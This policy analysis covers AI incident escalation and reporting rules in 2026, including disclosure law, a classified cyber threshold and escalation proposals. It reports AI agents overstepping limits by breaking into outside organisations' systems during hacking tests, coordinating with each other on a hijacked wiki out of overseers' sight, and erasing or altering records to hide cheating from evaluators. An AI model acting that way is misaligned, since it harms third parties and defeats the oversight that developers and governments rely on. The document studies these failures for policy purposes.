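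### OpenAI's escalation rules

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested that Congress ask OpenAI what internal rules, if any, governed when staff had to escalate such an incident to the company's leaders and report it to affected parties, law enforcement or government. It also suggested asking whether staff had followed those rules.

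The August report only partly answers this. OpenAI already had an incident response plan for AI safety, but it acknowledged that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developers did not intend. The protocol will list what staff must escalate and set a response for each level of severity. Examples include trying to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and defeating another company's security controls, all of which occurred before or during the July break-in.

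Whether staff broke an existing rule is still unclear. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that it was reviewing its process separately. Most likely, no rule on 27 June told the on-call staff to take the matter higher, so they used their own judgement and got it wrong. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if the people it alerts don't respond quickly, so that stopping it would not depend on someone senior enough being available.

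The outline of the new protocol covers who decides on telling affected parties about an incident, but it does not mention reporting to governments. A company could follow the protocol and officials might still learn of an incident only from the company's blog.

Republican and Democratic senators separately asked OpenAI for more information in September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley sent 16 questions, to be answered by 1 October. He called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour, and asked for internal messages showing how its leaders had made that decision. He also complained that the outside auditors, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had been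 given too little access. Asked for a response for *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the report the company had already published.

### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it stopped all its hacking tests and began searching 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. On 27 July it notified the outside firm that had helped run the tests and began contacting the three organisations. Anthropic published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

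The incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic searched. The earliest dated from April. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed anything, as Chan (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The third had not yet replied. Anthropic had kept records of the runs all along, and it took about a day to find the incidents in them, which had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

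Officials briefed in July had an incomplete count of the incidents. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It was still right not to wait, because the three organisations needed to secure their systems and a CRITIC is meant to be sent early and corrected later.

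Government testers had a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that the June order did not silence companies, because two of its three victims had noticed nothing and might never have complained. OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence, since Hugging Face had already gone public and the two companies' investigations were converging. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argues that companies face more pressure to disclose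 incidents that hurt outsiders than incidents inside their own systems, which can stay hidden.

A third case supports Greenblatt. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and left about 18,000 posts there over two months, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

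### What companies must report

Three sets of rules are relevant to these cases. They are separate from the earlier American and European duties to notify a government that a model had passed a certain amount of training compute. Those notifications would not have revealed a break-in.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
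| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm |
| Did the Hugging Face break-in trigger it? | Probably not | No | Probably, for the part played by a released model |

#### California

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", which O'Melveny, a law firm, lists in its summary:

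1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill puts the level at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring.

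OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident is deception, which the statute counts only when it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's report describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that evaluators would not see that they had cheated. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so the first condition is probably met, but the second is much more doubtful. Covino and colleagues conclude that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds of California, New York and Illinois, and that these laws require little more than a summary even when they apply.

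If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report what it discovered on 20 July. The 24-hour rule applies only when there is an imminent danger to life. Under that rule, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a company may report directly to a law enforcement or public safety agency.

California also requires regular reports that do not depend on an incident. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The requirement covers unreleased models, such as the one that did most of the damage in July, but a quarterly summary of risk assessments is unlikely to mention a strange alert on an internal server.

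#### New York

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. It does not take effect until January 2027, so it imposed no duty in July 2026. If it had been in force, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. The shorter deadline would have mattered little, because the incident probably did not meet New York's reporting threshold either.

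#### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible measures to correct them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay. The deadlines in days come from the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full.

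OpenAI probably had a duty to report GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the break-in, because that model was already on the market. It could argue that the duty didn't apply to the rest. The Next Web points out that Article 55 covers a model only once it is on the market, and OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to a research model that it never meant to release. Counting from 20 July, the code's five-day limit would have ended on 25 July. OpenAI told the Commission by the end of 21 July.

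The date from which the reporting deadline is counted matters much more. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of one of its own servers. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have argued that a fault inside its own research network had harmed nobody. Even a prompt report might not have led the AI Office to intervene within a day, but writing one would have forced someone senior at OpenAI to look at what the agents were doing.

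Anthropic's incidents involved at least one model on general sale, Claude Opus 4.7. The code's five-day limit, counted from 24 July, would have ended on 29 July. The Commission heard about the incidents before publication on 30 July, but its officials did not say on which day, so Anthropic may have narrowly met or missed the limit.

The Commission could not punish either company for a late report before 2 August, when its AI Office began enforcing the act (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has since filed a report on the German wiki. The Commission confirmed this but did not give the date, which is needed to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable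 harm, so it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied.

#### Federal law

The United States has no federal law on reporting such incidents, though a bill introduced in June would create one. In September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House's voluntary framework for testing new models contained no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. Everything the federal government learned in July about OpenAI's part in the break-in came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, helped by Hugging Face's notice.

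### Harm comes too late, and discovery may come later

Under the state laws, the duty to report depends mainly on harm. That keeps the number of reports small, but a rule triggered only by deaths or a billion dollars of damage cannot give strategic warning. The Hugging Face break-in mattered because it showed what models could do without human direction, while the damage was still slight. In signal detection terms, the legislators set the threshold very high and measured the wrong thing. Damage depends partly on luck, such as which company the models attack, and is a poor measure of how badly the developer's controls failed.

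Reporting deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. The ten-minute limit for a CRITIC has the same weakness. Anthropic took up to three months to discover its first three incidents and about seven months to discover the fourth. Regular searches of test records would have led to reports months earlier, while cutting California's deadline from 15 days to one would have sped them up by two weeks at most.

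### From a regulator to a head of government

A regulator who receives an incident report wants to know whether the company has fixed the fault and obeyed the law. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, stressed that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take. A president or prime minister needs to know whether the incident changes what the government should do, so it can still matter a great deal to them after the regulator has closed the case.

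California's attorney general or emergency office "may" share a report with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but does not have to, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 2027 the emergency office must also publish an annual summary, without names or details that would identify a company. An official could therefore handle an alarming report correctly without ever telling the governor or the president. The European rules likewise require reports to the AI Office and national authorities, but do not require anyone to inform the heads of the 27 governments.

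Officials also have to assess each report before passing it to leaders. According to CNAS, in July the American government's model-testing centre, then still called CAISI, had about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. An agency without enough specialists can either pass on every report or trust the company's own view of how serious the incident is.

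The Hugging Face case reached the White House quickly because OpenAI went there directly. By 21 July Hugging Face had expelled the intruders and OpenAI had stopped the test, so Trump had no urgent decision to make. The incident still belonged in his regular reading because the voluntary process he had set up in June assumes that the government can examine a dangerous model in time if it does so before release, and the model that did most of the damage was never going to be released. CNAS and Covino et al. both want the process to cover models that companies use only internally.

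The federal government seems to have learned of the break-in about a day after OpenAI understood what had happened, so on the public evidence it did not miss the incident. The failures came earlier, between OpenAI's on-call staff and their leaders, where no government rule applied.

British ministers handled AI incidents separately from the wider danger of AI. They reported the summer's incidents to Parliament, but Burnham's Cabinet committee was formed after a letter about AI in general.

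China connects the seriousness of an incident to the level of government more directly. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, names AI among the risks it covers. China sorts emergencies into four grades, from ordinary to especially serious, and a higher grade generally puts a higher level of government in charge. A non-binding 2025 guide from the national cybersecurity standards committee also applies four grades to security incidents in generative AI services. These grades give the official who receives a report a reason to pass it up without having to argue for it. But if they measure mainly damage, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would receive a low grade and stay with local officials.

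## The classified threshold for frontier models, June to December 2026

The American threshold of June 2026 depends on what a model could do, whereas China grades an incident mainly by the damage it has done. President Trump created the threshold on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A model whose hacking ability passes the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its maker can then let the government examine it before other organisations get access to it.

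### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 gave the Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of CISA 60 days to set up the process. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI, though CAISI staff were already testing frontier models.

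Clause (a) requires a classified benchmarking process. The officials must build a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, that covers "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also decide how well a model has to do to count as covered. They may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser and CISA's director. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or ruling that a particular model has crossed it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both.

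Clause (b) sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it "to other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before the first release to partners, although Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and other reporters described them as a period before public release. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, so under this rule the government could have had it from 8 March. The 30 days never begin for a model that its maker never plans to release, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

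Under clause (c), Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause does not limit officials' powers outside Section 3. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used export controls to require licences for two Anthropic models.

No clause requires anyone to tell the president that a model has crossed the threshold. The cyber director and the science adviser work in the White House and would probably know, since the NSA's director has to consult them, but they would decide for themselves whether to tell Trump. Writers for Lawfare called the section "conspicuously hands-off". The White House wanted to be seen as hands-off, and Fortune (2026) quotes its statement that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

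### The draft that Trump shelved in May

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the versions. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, although some in the industry wanted 14. The June order also added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because the versions were otherwise so similar.

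Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites one source who said Sacks also kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that the shelved draft was already voluntary, so he probably blocked a tougher version rather than softening that draft.

The shorter window has an advantage. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows by half in 90 days, so hospitals and banks that waited that long for a defensive tool might get one that other models had already surpassed. But CISA waited about eight weeks for access to Mythos in the spring. If the agencies are that slow again, the window will close before CISA, which helps protect power plants, has tried the model.

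The May draft also left it unclear whether a company could show its model to an allied government's testers during the window, as a source pointed out in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The June order didn't resolve this, and the question came up again in September.

### A framework for participants only

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini's sources described the document they reviewed as a draft and mentioned a possible further event, so officials may have kept changing it.

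The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to three sources in Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and intellectual property. Officials chose to keep the framework private anyway, and one told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". As a result, companies outside the process don't know its terms, and allied governments don't know whether they can be trusted partners.

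### Should the threshold be secret?

Officials have hardly defended the secrecy in public, but there is a reasonable case for it. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them, or stop just short of the threshold, much as a company can stay under a compute limit. Published tasks also end up in the training data of later models, making those models' scores a less reliable measure of their ability. A hostile government could use the tasks to learn which attacks worry the NSA most, and the threshold to learn how much hacking ability Washington thinks it can handle.

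These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide everything else. Examiners can publish a syllabus and a pass mark without publishing the questions. Secrecy also does little to stop big developers from gaming the assessments, because officials may share the assessments with them. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies will see at least part of it. Independent researchers, who have less reason to cheat and could check the results, may see nothing.

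The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that developers might not know in advance whether their models were covered, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. It also thought foreign developers might hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that outsiders could not judge "the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, argued that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate the most important technology in the world.

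The June order against Anthropic shows why it matters whether officials apply a threshold evenly. Officials said they singled out the company because no other model had reached Mythos's level. Congress, Anthropic and its rivals could have checked that claim against a public scale. The Next Web argued that the secret criteria and the 30-day preview together form a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. This is a little overstated because companies can still decline to take part, but a company that had just watched Anthropic lose two products for over two weeks might not feel free to refuse.

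Outsiders also cannot tell whether the threshold is in the right place. To count its hits and false alarms, they would need to know which models crossed it and what those models later did, and there is no public list of covered models.

Liu's proposal would improve the process without revealing the tasks. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres as assessors, such as those run by MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none are public yet. A second assessor would add work to a process that may have only 30 days. The proposal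 also falls short of what *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for, which is public benchmarks that anyone can interpret. Taylor set up CAISI, so he knows what government testers can do, but Liu's compromise looks safer for hacking tasks in particular.

Secrecy also causes a problem inside the government, because an official can't use a threshold to decide what to escalate unless she knows where it is. The analyst from the first section, whose unreleased model had broken into a mock corporate network, would have strong evidence that the model was covered. But unless she had permission to see the NSA's criteria, she could not cite them to persuade a reluctant superior to call the White House.

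### Whom the testers answer to

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

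The White House's control over the testers grew in stages. In October Reuters relayed a report that about six months earlier, around the time of the Mythos announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. The planned move of three senior officials to the White House was a further step, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

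The November report that staff at the renamed centre, CAISSI, were to answer informally to a White House office relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre was in a weak position to resist because its director had been hired and fired within days in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

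Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Testers who work close to the White House can escalate a result in an afternoon, but the inquiry into the Iraq estimate described a climate that discouraged doubt even though nobody had given an order. Cairncross has a say in the threshold, helps to manage the testers and helped to stop their reports, so a result he discounts has few other ways of reaching Trump.

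Trump opened one other route in October when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent would be members. Clayton's office is responsible for the CRITIC directive, whose foreign clause probably excludes a test inside an American company. He is the official best placed to widen that clause, and he now also coordinates AI policy.

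### The request about British testers

On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

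A senior American official said that the aim was to secure US systems before companies shared the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with events in June, when the British institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, unless the Americans had finished their own review first.

Securing American systems first would be a sensible reason to delay giving a hacking tool to foreign companies, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from a government laboratory that tests models. In April the institute's tests were the best independent evidence that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was sound, and they helped both the American and British governments. Without such results, a British prime minister has to rely on what the company or the Americans choose to pass on.

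The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Outsiders learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers. Although the order makes cooperation voluntary, Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. This fits the view Ropes & Gray published in June that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards that companies feel they have to meet.

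### What a hacking test leaves out

Trump's threshold covers only hacking, one of several dangers named in President Biden's 2023 order. This narrow scope has advantages. The NSA knows the subject, testers can tell clearly whether a break-in worked, and Mythos had just made the danger urgent. General-purpose models also tend to improve at many things together, so a cyber test may identify some models that are dangerous in other ways.

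It would not catch all of them:

- **Biology.** A specialised model trained mainly on genetic data, for which Biden's order had a separate limit, could help someone design a pathogen and be useless at hacking. The Journal's sources said officials were worried about biological weapons as well as cyberattacks in June, but the threshold reflects only the cyberattacks.
- **Loss of control.** The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled hackers, so a cyber test might well have flagged the model behind them. But a test of ability does not measure whether a model will use that ability without being asked.
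- **Automated AI research.** A model that speeds up its maker's own research could matter more to a president than any hacking tool, and the company might have good reason never to release it. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute put this possibility at the centre of their letter to Prime Minister Burnham. Nothing in Section 3 would bring it to the NSA's attention.

In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate but partly overlapping White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). ABC News reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. On 9 October Trump's new task force went further, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits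 Times, though no federal law yet requires them to.

### Triggers in the late-2026 proposals

The proposals that politicians and companies made in the autumn would let the government do much more than look at a model. They differ most in what would allow the government to act.

| Proposal | Trigger | Government action | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | Examine the model, if the company agrees | Nobody outside can check the threshold |
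| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits | Prohibit the system | Could outlaw existing AI |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | Block the model | Too weak; overrides some state laws |
| Amodei's outline, November | Risky training, or a model much stronger than the last | Block training; delay the model's use in building the next | "Regulatory capture" |

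Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the act to ban superintelligence. The magazine Reason argued that the act's list of traits would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar seemed to partly accept this complaint about false alarms in November, when he made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI his priority for the next Congress.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and pointed out that the evaluators who test models would not need a licence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

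The draft's requirement of an imminent catastrophe has the same weakness as the CRITIC directive's similar test, because a steady rise in ability doesn't happen on a particular date. If the requirement had governed the June decision, it would have protected Anthropic. Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's jailbreak threatened a catastrophe, and the public evidence came nowhere near showing that. But if a government waits for proof that a catastrophe is imminent, the model's files may already have been copied.

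Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed earlier triggers in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Unlike Section 3, these rules would cover models that a company never releases, and the waiting period is the only trigger in the table aimed specifically at AI research. "Much stronger" would still need a definition, and a loose one would lead to the same arguments as the NSA's threshold. Sacks, who had helped to cut the government's preview from 90 days to 30, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to suit themselves. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic could probably afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up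 could, but it does not show that the triggers are in the wrong place.

Thirty days of testing is a small burden on a developer, so the government can ask for it on much weaker evidence than it would need to block a product. Neither the June order nor any published rule specified how much more evidence officials needed to block one.

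## How escalation criteria for AI could be written

Officials can write down in advance how much evidence justifies calling the White House and how much justifies taking a product off the market. Researchers and think tanks have been drafting such rules for AI since 2024, and health and cybersecurity officials have worked with similar ones for years. None of the AI drafts could be used as written, mostly because they leave out the numbers.

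### Four American proposals

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) splits the government's task into detecting a threat, escalating it and responding. Wasil and colleagues think escalation could easily fail. A staff member might hear that a model has a dangerous ability and not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who can't see why a model that speeds up AI research is a security problem. They propose an AI emergency preparedness office, inspired by the White House's pandemic office, that would talk regularly to staff at the leading developers and alert the president and the national security advisers. If such an office had been interviewing staff monthly, it might have learned in June 2026 that OpenAI agents had reached the internet without permission in late May. Wasil and colleagues also want "red-lines" or "triggers" that set off response plans,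 but leave others to choose them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* describes in more detail the route a report should take. "Finders", such as company staff or outside testers, would report a dangerous ability to a coordinator at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The coordinator would pass the report to "defenders", a working group led by whichever agency knows the subject. Reporting would be compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The president and the National Security Council would take over only for very severe and pressing risks, such as a threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths. The coordinating office would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

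The memo's worked example is close to what happened with Mythos Preview. In the example, a company finds that its model can break into simulated computer systems, and the coordinator alerts CISA, which arranges for the owners of critical systems to use the model to find their own flaws. In 2026, however, CISA had to wait weeks for access to Mythos Preview. The compulsory duty has the same limit as Biden's order, so it would also have missed DeepSeek's models.

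Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, tries to settle what counts as an incident before one occurs. His regime has three phases:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, a company writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks, for instance because it cannot help a non-expert attack a power grid.
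2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident. The company must report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary.
3. The agency investigates the cause and can order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

Ortega borrowed the idea from industries that report near misses. In 2024 an American nuclear plant notified its regulator because a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Such a rule would give much earlier warning than California's, which depends mainly on deaths or heavy damage. But Ortega doesn't say how strong the evidence must be that an event "weakens" a claim. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have counted as an incident if any successful bypass weakens the claim that the safeguards work, but perhaps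 not if the bypass has to give an attacker something new. His regime also covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. He notes that companies could write such cases for internal models too.

CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) focuses on institutions and recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate other agencies and prepare contingency plans for particular scenarios so that officials could act quickly. Another plan would make information-sharing and testing compulsory if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. After Mythos, Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre.

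| Proposal | What sets off an alert | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Red lines, still to be chosen | The president and national security advisers, from a new office |
| Federation of American Scientists | A dangerous ability found in a model | A Commerce Department coordinator, then a lead agency; the president for the gravest risks |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a company's safety case | A government agency, within 24 hours |
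| CNAS | Scenarios in contingency plans | CAISI and an interagency group |

Only Wasil and colleagues would make alerting the president a routine duty of the office that receives the reports, and they give no numerical thresholds for when it should do so.

### Company thresholds are mostly words

A government could rely on the thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves instead of writing its own, since some companies already link theirs to notifying officials. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic committed to telling a government entity about models that need more than a certain level of security, and Google DeepMind promised to share information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical level.

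Officials can't predict from these promises when they will hear anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on setting numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. Typical policies refer to "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. The scores cover only written policies, so a company with a vague policy may be more careful in practice.

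OpenAI came closest to setting a numerical threshold. For AI that improves itself, the threshold is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An official can check whether this has happened, but the warning would come late. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would already have made as much progress as 15 months would have brought at the old pace.

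### Four questions about an outbreak

The World Health Organization has had a working escalation rule since it revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. A country that detects an unusual health event has 48 hours to assess it, according to WHO's *Reporting events*, by answering four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
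- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If two or more answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The official form, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, lists diseases that countries must report without answering the questions, including smallpox, SARS and any new type of human influenza. Countries must also answer the questions for events of unknown cause.

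*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the rule on 175 past events. One investigator answered the four questions using only what was known at the time. Three experts who had not seen his answers then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. They identified 46, and the rule would have escalated 44 of these, along with 80 of the other 129. That is a hit rate of 96 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 62 per cent, or a d′ of about 1.4, compared with about 2.5 for the imaginary security office that reviewed 1,000 technical developments a year.

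Edelstein and colleagues think the WHO's trade-off is right because a missed epidemic is so harmful and countries send few notifications. Their results for each question are more useful to anyone copying the rule. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later view only half the time on seriousness and 58 per cent of the time on unusualness. Agreement was 81 per cent on international spread and 96 per cent on travel and trade restrictions, though the last figure may be high partly because countries rarely impose them. People judge concrete questions better than questions about importance, so "is it serious?" is a poor basis for a rule about AI.

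### A scale from 0 to 5

American cyber officials grade an incident before deciding who should handle it. A presidential directive of 2016, PPD-41, came with a severity scale that SecurityWeek describes and that CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* set out in full:

| Level | Expected effect on public health, national security, the economy and similar interests |
|---|---|
| 0, white | None, or the report is unsubstantiated |
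| 1, green | Unlikely to have an impact |
| 2, yellow | May have an impact |
| 3, orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact |
| 4, red | Likely to have a significant impact |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives |

An incident officially counts as "significant" at level 3 or above, although that word appears in the definition of level 4. A civilian federal agency must report a possible breach of its systems to CISA within an hour of its security team identifying it, and CISA sends back a risk rating within another hour. If the incident reaches level 3, CISA suggests that the agency declare it "major", which would require the agency to notify Congress within seven days. CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025), a draft of the national response plan, describes two groups that deal with incidents needing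 federal coordination, one handling policy and the other coordinating the response.

The directive's advantage over the WHO's rule is that the grade determines the response, but people may grade the same incident differently. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, argued that the directive had no standard method of ranking incidents and that improvised judgements would slow the response. CISA partly addresses this problem with a scoring system that weighs eight attributes, such as how deep in a network the intruder got.

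The cyber scale also measures harm, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been rated level 2. An AI scale could grade the model instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government scientists and security agencies define hazard levels for AI, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and test the AI levels against real incidents. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

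### The seven parts of a criterion

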